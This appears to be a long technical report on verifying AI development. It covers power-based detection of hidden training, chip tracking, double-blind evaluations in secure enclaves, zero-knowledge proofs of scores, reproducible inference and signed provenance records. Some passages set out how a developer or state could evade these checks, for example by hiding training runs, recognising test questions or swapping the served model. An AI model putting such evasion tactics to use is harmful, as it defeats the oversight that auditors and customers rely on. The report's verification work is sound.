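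*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect training hidden inside workloads declared as inference, using a passive power meter. In long runs, its statistical test detects most cases within a day. This result applies to synchronous training, in which the chips work through each step together.

A power meter reveals little about what a model is working on, which makes it easier for a company to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a model answering questions about sport looks much the same in such measurements as one answering questions about cybersecurity. This lack of detail also limits the evidence, because a verifier can estimate the work done only within a margin, and a small hidden run could fit inside it. The risk grows as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

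Baker outlined another approach, based on memory, at the FAR.AI workshop. Suppose a chip has 94 gigabytes of memory and its declared job uses 60. The verifier sends 34 gigabytes of random data, which the operator cannot compress, and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If a hidden model occupied that space, the operator could not answer from the chip's own memory, but it could fetch the answers from another machine.

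*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) surveys older versions of this test, which aimed to confirm that a device had erased malicious software. Until 2019, all software-based versions assumed that the device could not get outside help, which would be hard to ensure in a data centre full of connected machines. Some newer versions use the speed of the reply to check that it came from nearby.

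These measurements do not help with a building that the verifier does not know about, so the evidence there comes from counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that manufacturers have made 20.2 million AI chips and that 15.7 million of them can be traced to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but the estimate does not fully rule out a hidden site of that size, or one with 10,000 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed above, the smaller site would reach 10^25 operations in about a month.

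Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, using hard-to-forge identifiers, cameras and inspections of random samples. This works best for chips not yet made, because the verifier would have to reconstruct the history of existing ones.

### Rival states

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, states that agreed to halt or limit AI development would need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that the political feasibility of such an agreement can depend on whether states can check compliance.

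Unlike Marlow, a state that wanted to cheat would control the data centre, the police and possibly the chip maker, and could spend years looking for a flaw. The FAR.AI account concludes that signed statements from trusted hardware inside such a state's data centre are unlikely to be enough by themselves, and that measurements from outside may resist some kinds of manipulation better. But the inspected state also has reason to distrust the sensors, since a rival could build one that steals model weights or sabotages the chips.

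Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides should agree on simple, open designs, and that the inspected state should scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The verifier could supply and secure a small computing cluster for replaying declared training steps, while the inspected state would control what information leaves the room.

They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover both declared and undeclared runs.

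| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips log and sign what they run | a rival may control the design or find a flaw |
| Network taps | traffic between chips does not match the declared work | the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | power use does not match the declared work | wide margins of error |
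| Whistleblowers | staff report it | accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | staff contradict one another | some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | spies or intercepted messages expose it | other states cannot easily check the findings |

The layers are most useful where more than one can detect the same kind of cheating. If a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre, and better proofs of training would not change that choice. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress. The last three need no new technology, and states have long used them in arms control.

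Those human layers work because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If AI agents take over more of the engineering, fewer people would need to know about a secret run.

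## Validating a model when the test and the weights are both secret

Even with a complete record of Heron's training, Dana would not know how well Heron writes code or whether it would help someone build a weapon. Somebody has to test the finished model, and a credible test needs both the weights and a set of questions. Marlow will not hand over the weights, because anyone with a copy has the whole product. The auditor also has to keep the questions secret, since Marlow could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean little.

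Trainers guard weights for commercial reasons, to which *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds national security and the risk of misuse. It suggests that a company may limit access even among its own staff. Auditors therefore usually test a commercial model through its API, the online service that answers customers' queries, so the trainer can see every question in plain text. The trainer can promise not to store the questions, but the auditor cannot check that. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

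### A score signed inside an enclave

Both sides can send their secrets to an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that does this in three stages:

1. Preparation. If the model is too large for the enclave, a first enclave compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed copy.
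2. Audit. A fresh enclave creates an encryption key and attests to the key and its own software. The trainer and the auditor each check the attestation, then encrypt the weights and the test for that enclave alone. It runs the test, releases one overall score, and signs a statement containing the hashes of the model and the test and the score. A transparency log stores the statement.
3. Use. A customer's questions go to an enclave that loads the model only if its hash matches the logged one. With every answer, the customer receives a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the score.

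Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights, using an Amazon enclave without a GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a rented GPU. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The 21.7-fold cost they report is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expected an enclave with a GPU to be far cheaper.

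An auditor who distrusts one chip maker can repeat the test in enclaves from several makers. This strengthens the evidence for the score but weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could leak the weights and the questions.

### The double-blind pilots

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, software that lets organisations compute on each other's private data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on an NVIDIA H100 enclave. The pilot was a rehearsal that used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

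The first pilot with real secrets came in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set about harmful content in Singapore.

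The enclave also had to protect each side's code. A trainer's program for running a model can reveal the model's design, and an auditor's program can reveal how the test works. But if neither side reads the other's program, either program could send secrets out of the enclave. PySyft lets each side hide part of its code if that part calls only functions on an agreed list. These functions perform operations such as matrix addition and cannot use the network. Each side reads the rest of the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve. The side that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

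Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this design in three ways:

- Gemini's software contains proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys.
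- Google's own service signed and checked the attestation.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. The design protects an auditor as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude, but here the cloud company was also the party that was not supposed to see the questions. The pilot is good evidence that the method works in practice, but weaker evidence that it would stop a dishonest trainer who also ran the cloud.

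Computing is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% extra computing for this kind of enclave, and say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort. Size is also becoming less of a problem, at least for running a finished model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It reports that ordinary answers took 5% to 7% longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave.

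Pour Demain also wanted to examine the model's internal values while it ran, since some faults do not show in the answers. Copying out these values in the enclave was 33% to 38% slower than doing the same work without protection. Encryption slows only the traffic between the main processor and the GPUs. Normally the processor starts all the work for a token with one instruction, but the copying tool needs hundreds of instructions per token, and each has to cross the encrypted link.

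### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm a score without an enclave. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on a public test, and proves that each answer came from weights with that hash. A further proof can combine the answers into one score, so the trainer doesn't have to publish the answers.

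A language model needs a new proof for every token it writes. For a tiny model with 250,000 weights, one proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key file, though anyone could check it in under three seconds. At that speed, one machine would need 32 days to produce the proofs for a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers. Another weakness was that the test was public, so Marlow could train a model on the questions and then truthfully prove that it scored very well.

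Liang and colleagues' 2026 system closes that loophole by making the trainer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions. Generating a proof for a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the auditor can check it in less than half a second. For 13 billion weights, they report 131 seconds, so 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU. These times are sums of separately measured operations on artificial data.

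The trainer still sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them to make the proof. Marlow could not use them to improve its score on this test, but it could train its next model on them, so the auditor would need new questions every time. This arrangement may suit an auditor with a large supply of ordinary text, but not one whose questions are dangerous in themselves or took experts months to write.

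### Refereed Learning

Sometimes nobody can afford to check a model's answers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) gives the example of two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may mean making and purifying the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope. A researcher would ordinarily need thousands of these experiments to compare the two models' error rates to within one percentage point.

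Canetti and colleagues use two rivals, each trying to promote one of the models. The researcher acts as judge and picks proteins at random, and both rivals report each model's predictions and the true answers. The judge accepts the values on which the rivals agree. If they disagree anywhere, the judge checks one disputed value, which takes at most one experiment. This shows that one rival lied, and the judge uses the other's values for everything. The method assumes that at least one rival is honest, as Verde does when it settles disputes over training.

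Comparing two models is harder when both are very accurate, for example when one is wrong on one protein in a million and the other on two. A random sample of ordinary size would probably contain no errors. The judge therefore looks only at proteins on which the models disagree, since the others add equally to both error rates. The rivals help find a random sample of these proteins, using a procedure that lets the judge detect a biased sample. The judge then almost always chooses a model whose error rate is at most, say, 10% higher than the better model's.

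At that precision, the rivals may have to examine every possible input, and the number of inputs doubles with each extra bit of length. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this. The looser comparison, to within a percentage point, does not have this problem.

The weights can stay secret because the protocol needs only the models' answers. But each rival must be able to query the other's model, and both see the questions. The method also needs questions with definite right answers, so it would suit a test of protein predictions better than a test of whether a chatbot gives harmful advice. The paper is purely mathematical and tests no real models.

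| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Who sees the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion weights, compressed | 48 times the price of a GPU | auditor |
| Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | under 5% extra computing (NVIDIA's figure) | auditor |
| South and colleagues | about 1 million weights (250,000 for a language model) | 46 minutes per token for the language model | everyone |
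| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per 512 tokens, main operations only | auditor, then trainer |
| Canetti and colleagues | none | one check by the judge | judge and both rivals |

### What has to accompany a score

If an enclave reports that Heron answered 61% of a secret test correctly, and a rival model is known to have scored 64%, Dana cannot compare the two scores without knowing how each model was tested. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, Llama 3.1 scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test with its weights compressed to 4 bits. On a GPU, with 16-bit weights and a different limit on text length, it scored 58.9%. For comparison, they cite a published score of 66.7%, obtained with five worked examples in the prompt.

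The number of attempts matters as much as the settings. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best one. A score near 50% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way. If 27 equally good versions were each tested on a separate set of 500 questions, the best score would on average be four or five points too high by chance.

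Trainers already publish some of this information. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact model name, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks tokens), the amount of reasoning allowed, and the number of attempts at each question, which is one unless otherwise noted. Tests of AI agents require more information because the result also depends on the harness that gives the model its tools. For one programming test, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) averages five runs with an internal version of Google's harness, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, even with full access to the model.

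The in-toto format that trainers use to sign models could also hold test results. A record for Heron might look like this:

```
SUBJECT
  heron-weights-1    sha256 4be1...07
  heron-weights-2    sha256 c920...5a
  heron-config       sha256 17d8...e3

PREDICATE TYPE       test result, version 1

PREDICATE
  test               1,000 questions, commitment 2a9c...71
  prompt template    sha256 d046...e8, date fixed at 1 April 2026
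  tools              none
  sampling           always the top-scoring token, at most 2,048 tokens
  number format      16-bit
  software           container image sha256 61fb...3c
  hardware           one H100, 32 requests per batch
  scoring code       sha256 a7e5...19
  attempts           one per question; third run of this test on Heron
  result             610 correct
  transcript         commitment f38d...b2
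```

The line about the third run is the hardest to verify, because Marlow could have tested Heron elsewhere under another name. If the test exists only inside the auditor's enclaves, the auditor can count the runs.

Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, already logs the model, settings, prompts, answers and scores for each run. Publishing this log would reveal a secret test, so the auditor could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the log. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

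### Why a repeated test gives different answers

With a full record, the auditor may still get different answers on a second run, because a language model's output often varies between runs even when it always picks the token with the highest score instead of sampling at random.

A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can make the GPU add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines identified this as the main reason that servers give varying answers. Its remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, like DeepSeek's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that these kernels make matrix multiplication about 20% slower.

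Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but Cooper and colleagues found near-ties at about 1% of positions. A 1,000-token answer would have around ten, and if the other token is chosen at one of them, the rest of the answer can change completely. They ran three models on four tests in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed on at least one GPU type for 31% to 100% of the problems. They also cite an earlier study in which one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% with the type and number of GPUs and the batch size.

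Answers sometimes differ only because the prompt changed. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so a test that runs past midnight gives the model a different prompt. When Cooper and colleagues compared GPUs over two calendar days, the date change alone made the hardware appear to have changed the answer on up to 37.6% of the problems.

Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits, and adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. It also avoids the GPU's special matrix circuits, which round differently between GPU generations. Its matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPU types. Across all the models and tests, only one problem still got a different text, and its final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced this difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does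 not control. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, the leading earlier method, which also calculates in 32 bits.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego et al., 2026) keeps the standard kernels and fixes the shape of the batch instead. A prompt of 180 tokens, for example, always goes into a row of 192 positions in a batch with a fixed number of rows, so the GPU processes a grid of the same size even when other customers' requests change. When those other requests changed, repeated requests gave the same text in 53% of comparisons with ordinary batching and in all of them with BlockLock, which took less than 1% longer to answer.

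BlockLock works only if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same and the kernels give repeatable results. On an H100, Qi and colleagues found an attention kernel that gave varying results even for a single request running alone, so they had to switch it off. BlockLock therefore suits an auditor who can use the trainer's own set-up, while ReproFuse is more useful to one with a different NVIDIA GPU.

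### Whether the served model is the tested one

A believable score for Heron is of little use to Dana if Marlow tests one model and sells another. Marlow might do this to save money, for example by serving a compressed version when its machines are busy. An employee or an intruder could also replace the weights without Marlow's knowledge. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, showing which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods. It also seems commercially useful, because trainers want to detect tampering too.

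With attestation, the enclave that answers Dana's question signs the model's hash, as in the third stage of Attestable Audits. This requires Dana to trust the chip maker and Marlow to run its whole service in enclaves.

Proofs avoid that, but they are slow. South and colleagues suggest giving the customer the answer at once and the proof later, or only if the customer challenges the answer. The trainer must then prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash as the ones behind the published score. A successful proof covers only that answer, so customers or auditors would have to challenge answers at random. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to prove each layer of the model separately and link the proofs by hashes. For a model with 12 layers, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes. An auditor who can't check them all can start with the layers where an error would change the answer most,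 but has no guarantee about the others.

Recomputation takes less compute. Marlow logs the questions and answers, and a trusted machine holding the tested weights repeats a random sample of them. If another model produced 5% of the answers and the auditor repeats 100, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.6%. A substitute can still give the same answer as the tested model, especially to short questions, and the log must contain the random seed if the model does not always pick the top token. If inference isn't repeatable, a change in batch size can also change the answers, and the auditor can't tell that from a swapped model.

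An outsider with no access to Marlow's machines can still compare answers statistically. If the tested Heron gets 70% of a set of questions right, someone who sends 400 such questions to the API should see about 280 correct answers, give or take nine. A cheaper model that gets 60% right would give about 240, far outside that range. But if Marlow sent only a tenth of its traffic to the cheaper model, the expected number would be 276, which is within the range, and the outsider would notice nothing. Marlow could also recognise the test questions and send them to the real Heron, so the questions have to look like ordinary customers' requests.

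Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype of such a check, called "provable inference", which signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a particular set of weights. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to work on other security improvements first. On 19 October it reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

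Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it wants high assurance that nobody has altered the tokens and thinks there are several ways to get it. The October update describes checks that the company runs on itself and does not mention a way for customers or auditors to verify the signatures. Until customers or auditors can do so, outsiders must rely on Anthropic's word that the check works and uses the weights that outside evaluators tested.

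## Joining the evidence of several organisations

Anthropic's check of its own outputs covers one stage of a model's lifecycle at one company. To find out what data a deployed model was trained on, a customer usually needs evidence from several companies, each of which saw only its own part of the work.

### Heron's path from data supplier to customer

Suppose Marlow buys Heron's legal texts from a supplier, Bexley, and rents 512 chips from a cloud company, Orrin. An evaluator, Tern, tests the finished model, and Dana's company adapts it to answer its customers' questions. Each company signs records of its own work. An auditor can join two records only where the hash of one company's output equals the hash of the next company's input, but the files change in most handovers, so the hashes usually won't match.

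Bexley delivers a million documents and signs their Merkle root. Marlow deletes 150,000 duplicates before training, so the root in Heron's training record covers the other 850,000 documents and differs from Bexley's. To connect the two roots, Marlow has to record the filtering program and its settings. The auditor can then run the program on Bexley's copy and check whether the remaining documents have the root in Heron's record. The auditor also has to check that the training batches came from those documents, by rebuilding a few batches from the sampling rules and seed and comparing their hashes with those logged during the run.

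*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the step between raw data and training data as a gap in current methods. Trainers often filter data with another AI model, for example to remove copyrighted images, and a full proof would have to cover that model's decisions. A camera can sign a photograph in the C2PA format, but even a small edit, such as cropping, invalidates the signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but the auditor then has to trust that software.

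*Attestream* (2026) records deliveries of data on a blockchain, signed by both the supplier and the buyer, so Marlow could not later deny receiving the texts and Bexley could not claim to have sent different ones. When the buyer trains a model, it registers the model's hash with links to the delivery and to any earlier version of the model. The blockchain program checks that the links have the right type and that the right company made them. Like other signed records, these cannot show that the training used the delivery or that the buyer declared every delivery it used.

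Marlow then sends Orrin the data and a container image with the training software. If Orrin's machines have trusted hardware, they can sign the hashes of what they loaded, and these must match the hashes in Heron's training record. The container hash covers a lot of code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects pulls in 11,508 packages. Whenever a chip fails and Orrin restarts the run, the hash of the new starting state must match that of a checkpoint the machines saved earlier. Otherwise somebody could have swapped the weights during the interruption.

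Marlow releases a converted version of the last checkpoint. The checkpoint contains the optimiser state as well as the weights, in pieces from many chips and often at higher precision. Marlow drops the optimiser state, rounds the weights to 16 bits and writes them into two files, so all the hashes change. Cesarano and Monperrus note that format conversion, unlike training, typically gives identical output from identical input. An auditor who has the last checkpoint can therefore repeat the conversion and compare the result with the released files.

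Tern's test record must list the same files as Heron's training record. Both records shown in earlier sections list the weights and the configuration but not the tokenizer. With a different tokenizer, Heron would receive different numbers for the same text and might score differently, even though every listed hash would match.

Dana's company fine-tunes Heron on 4,000 support conversations and compresses the result to 4 bits. The deployed file has a new hash, so Tern's score of 61% does not apply to it. A new record listing Heron, the fine-tuning data and the compression program lets the auditor trace the deployed model back to Heron, but Tern still has to test the compressed model.

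Finally, the server has to show which file it is running. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a certificate for every answer, containing hashes of the question, answer and weights, along with the compression level and software version. A security chip signs the certificate because the company could edit its own server logs. But the chip signs whatever values the software gives it, so the auditor also needs evidence that the software is the approved version.

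### The effect of a missing link

| Handover | What must match | What nobody can confirm if the link is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bexley to Marlow | supplier's root, filter's input and output, batches | that Heron learned from the licensed texts |
| Marlow to Orrin | container, data, state at each restart | that the stated procedure produced the last checkpoint |
| Last checkpoint to release | input and output of the conversion | that the released Heron came from this run |
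| Marlow to Tern | every file that affects the answers | that the score belongs to Heron |
| Marlow to Dana's company | Heron's hash, fine-tuning data, compression program | that any earlier evidence applies to the deployed model |

Suppose Marlow trains Heron with perfect records, then spends five more hours training it on a well-known test and converts the weights without recording the conversion. Bexley's and Orrin's evidence is still true of the last checkpoint, and Tern's is true of the released files. Dana's company also has a valid trace from its deployed model to those files. But nobody can connect the released files to the last checkpoint, so Dana cannot rely on anything Bexley or Orrin signed.

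Small doubts also add up. If an auditor is 95% sure of each of the five handovers, and the doubts are independent, the auditor can be only 77% sure of the whole chain.

### Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a system that creates these links while the work is going on. The three researchers, from Intel Labs, designed it for companies that pay an outside service to process their data or train their models. Atlas has four main parts:

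- An attestation client runs beside each job on the service's machines. It hashes every file that enters or leaves the job, monitors the job, and signs a record at the end.
- A trusted execution environment runs the job and generates the signing key, which makes it harder for the service's own staff to interfere.
- A transparency log stores the records, together with "golden values", the hashes that the files and software ought to have.
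- A verification service checks files and records against the log for customers, auditors and the clients themselves.

Each record contains the hash of the record for each input, as in the chain Sharif proposes, so an auditor could follow the hashes from Dana's fine-tuned model back to the filtering of Bexley's texts.

Before a job uses a file, the client calls the verification service to check it. The service verifies the signatures and compares the file's hash with the golden value. Next it checks the attestations to see whether the expected software ran the expected operations. It then follows the chain of records back as far as the customer's policy requires. To shorten this search, Atlas can give every job its own Merkle tree and include the root of the earlier job's tree in the later job's tree.

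Spoczynski and colleagues built their prototype from existing parts: Kubeflow, an open-source program for running machine-learning jobs in sequence; C2PA's record format; Intel's protected virtual machines; and Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The client runs in a separate container, so the training code needed little change.

They tried the prototype in two case studies. In the first, they fine-tuned a version of BERT, an older language model, and followed it from the pretrained weights to deployment. In the second, they fine-tuned the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel processors. Each training example consisted of a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one. The records tracked the settings and training progress for two base models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B.

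Training overhead stayed below 8% in every test, and in the BERT study most of it came from writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and running checks in parallel and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary. They analyse possible attacks theoretically and do not report carrying out any.

Atlas could not cover a run like Heron's, which used 512 chips. GPU attestation was still poorly supported, and the researchers left training across several protected machines to future work. For convenience, the prototype also ran its verification service inside the client, on the machines it was supposed to check.

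Atlas depends on the honesty of whoever runs the log, and its designers expect some operators to be model vendors. If Marlow ran the log for Heron, it would control the golden values. Atlas would then protect Marlow against a dishonest cloud company but give Dana little protection against Marlow.

Intel released part of the system as a free tool, *Atlas CLI*, which Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller describe in *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*. Users can store the records in local files, a database or Rekor, and the protected environment is optional. The documentation for version 0.3.0 still warns against using the tool in production.

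### Other ways to join the parts

At an OpenSSF event on 6 October 2026, two Dell engineers, Sun and Evans (2026), presented a similar chain in a working pipeline. Many companies already use a lineage tool that records which jobs read and wrote which files, but an administrator can usually edit those records. Sun and Evans used a lineage tool called Marquez and wrote adapters that turn events from such tools into signed tokens, in a format that the IETF designed for hardware attestation. Sigstore signatures and SLSA statements cover the models themselves. The pipeline can hold back a step until it has valid attestations for that step, and it detects stages that ran unverified or in the wrong order. For example, it could detect that Tern had tested Heron before the last round of fine-tuning. Their design is easier to adopt than Atlas because it reuses tools that companies already have, but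 they demonstrated it on one pipeline and not across a chain of separate companies.

In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison presents a commercial product from EQTY Lab that issues certificates from NVIDIA and Intel chips and displays the lineage in a viewer. The company reports 10% overhead for a medical-imaging model.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace trust in the chips, but they have to be linked. Balan and colleagues point out that a proof of training shows only that a properly trained model exists, and a proof of an answer shows only that some model gave it. A customer also needs proof that the two models are the same. A single proof of everything would be wasteful because it would prove the training again for every answer. They propose instead that each stage check the commitments from the stage before, do its own work, commit to its output and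 prove all of this together. The proof systems for training and for answers often round numbers differently, which makes them hard to connect. ZKAUDIT, an earlier system, showed that a link is possible, but in 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no complete pipeline. *Composable Attestation* (2026) proposes combining the evidence of many participants so that a new participant's evidence can be added efficiently.

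### A common family of records

The companies in Heron's chain would find it easier to connect their evidence if all of it had the same outer form. Every record would give its subject, the signer, the claim, the supporting evidence, whoever checked it, and links to earlier and later records. Four kinds would cover most needs:

- a training contribution, in which Bexley states that its licensed texts went into Heron;
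- an evaluation, in which Tern states what it tested and how;
- an output, in which the server's operator states that an answer came from a certain model;
- a later use, in which a software company states that it used Heron to write a program.

Advocates of such a family of attestations want to change what AI companies pay for. Anyone who obtains a copy of Bexley's texts can train on them, but only a company that deals with Bexley can show customers Bexley's signature. If customers valued the signature, publishers could sell something that AI companies cannot get by scraping. Advocates would start with evaluations, because outside testing of models already attracts funding and attention, and extend the format to training data later.

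This depends on customers caring, but many will choose a model by its answers and price. Companies might also compete on whatever is easiest to count. A developer of a medical model could advertise that 300 doctors had reviewed its answers, even if each had spent only five minutes on them. The records also show where an answer came from, but not whether it is right.

### What to publish and what to keep back

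Bexley, Marlow and the others will not publish everything in their records, so a shared layer needs at least three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Examples for Heron | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | hashes of the released files, signers, dates, test score | anyone |
| Auditor only | names of datasets, filter settings, sampled batches and checkpoints | an auditor under contract |
| Committed | random seeds, learning-rate schedule, Tern's unused questions | nobody until the owner opens the commitment |

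If Marlow published the plain Merkle root of Bexley's million documents, a rival who had bought the same collection could calculate the root and learn that Heron used it. Marlow can publish a commitment instead. But Bexley and Marlow each use their own random string, so their commitments would differ even for the same documents, and the auditor would have to open both to compare them.

Balan and colleagues similarly suggest that a regulator check proofs privately and issue a compliance certificate, because many proof systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture.

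In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose that the record list a "known unknown" wherever a company does not have information or will not give it. Leaving the field out would make an incomplete record look complete. They expect many such entries because the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret.

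### Who holds the keys

Each company should sign only what it can observe. Orrin can sign what its machines loaded, and Tern can sign the score. If Marlow held all the keys, it could write the whole chain alone. *AIBoMGen* allows for separate signing by letting outside platforms sign the later stages, such as deployment, with their own keys.

Sigstore accepts its own short-lived certificates, an organisation's existing certificates, and certificates that signers issue to themselves. No third party vouches for the signer's name on a self-issued certificate, so Dana would have to get Bexley's key from Bexley before relying on it.

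Separate keys do not help if an attacker takes over the system that uses them. Cesarano and Monperrus report that early in 2026 attackers exploited the automated release process of LiteLLM, a tool for calling AI models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. If such a process signs releases automatically, the attackers' version would also have a valid signature. The companies therefore need a way to announce that a key or process is compromised, and from what date, so that auditors can still accept older records.

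### How long to keep the evidence

Checkpoints, unlike signed records, are too large to keep indefinitely. For a model with 70 billion weights, a hundred full checkpoints at four bytes per number take about 84 terabytes, which would cost about $1,700 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte. This is little next to the cost of training, but someone has to pay it for as long as the checkpoints might be needed for an audit or a lawsuit. A reasonable minimum is to keep them as long as anyone uses the model or a descendant of it, such as Dana's.

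However, privacy law may require Marlow to delete a document if a person in Bexley's texts has a right to be forgotten, and nobody can then replay the steps that used it. The auditor should therefore replay a sample soon after the run and sign the result, which remains useful after the deletion. If the training record holds a commitment for each document, Marlow can also destroy the random string used in the deleted document's commitment, so that the remaining hash reveals nothing about the person.

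### Changing formats without losing old records

Since nobody can update a signed record, a shared layer should give every format a version number, and checking programs should keep reading the old versions. If a later version adds a field for the tokenizer, programs should treat that field as "not recorded" in Heron's older record. To correct a record, the signer adds a new one that contains the old one's hash. Each record should also include the name of its hash function. If SHA-256 began to weaken, the log's operators could hash the old entries again with a stronger function, as long as they did so before anyone could forge an entry.

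Agreeing on the fields is harder. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for listing software components, have separate extensions for AI. Friedman and Leiserson say that developers have not yet agreed on the minimum that a record must contain. They think some items, such as a model's name and version, are ready for general use, though even names cause trouble because people abbreviate and reuse them. A dataset's country of origin is much harder to record, because many datasets mix sources from several countries. Standards for distributing zero-knowledge proofs are further off, according to Balan and colleagues, because the proof systems keep changing.

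### One service or agreed interfaces

A single service that stored everyone's records would be simple to search and could reject a record with a broken link, as Attestream's blockchain does. But its operator would learn who buys data from whom and which models are in preparation, and the evidence would be at risk if the operator closed or came under government pressure.

Agreed interfaces avoid this. Each company would keep its own files and choose its own tools, as Sun and Evans did, and the companies would share only the record formats, the rules for links and a way to request evidence. Several independent logs would hold the hashes. Auditors would have to compare the logs, and some links would lead to companies that no longer answer. Agreed interfaces still seem the better choice for competing companies, because none has to hand its records to a service that a rival might control.

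### Who pays and who gains

Marlow would bear most of the cost. It would have to make its training repeatable, store checkpoints and pay staff to answer auditors, while Bexley would only have to hash and sign its files. If Atlas's upper figure of 8% applied to a training run costing $100 million, the records alone would cost $8 million. The share may well be smaller for large runs, but nobody has measured it.

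Much of the benefit of joining training records goes to companies other than the trainers who pay for them. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in December 2023 researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset behind Stable Diffusion and many other image generators, and that nobody could list all the affected models. With joined records, a company could look them up. A talk announced by OpenSSF (2025) describes using such records to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset before anyone deploys it.

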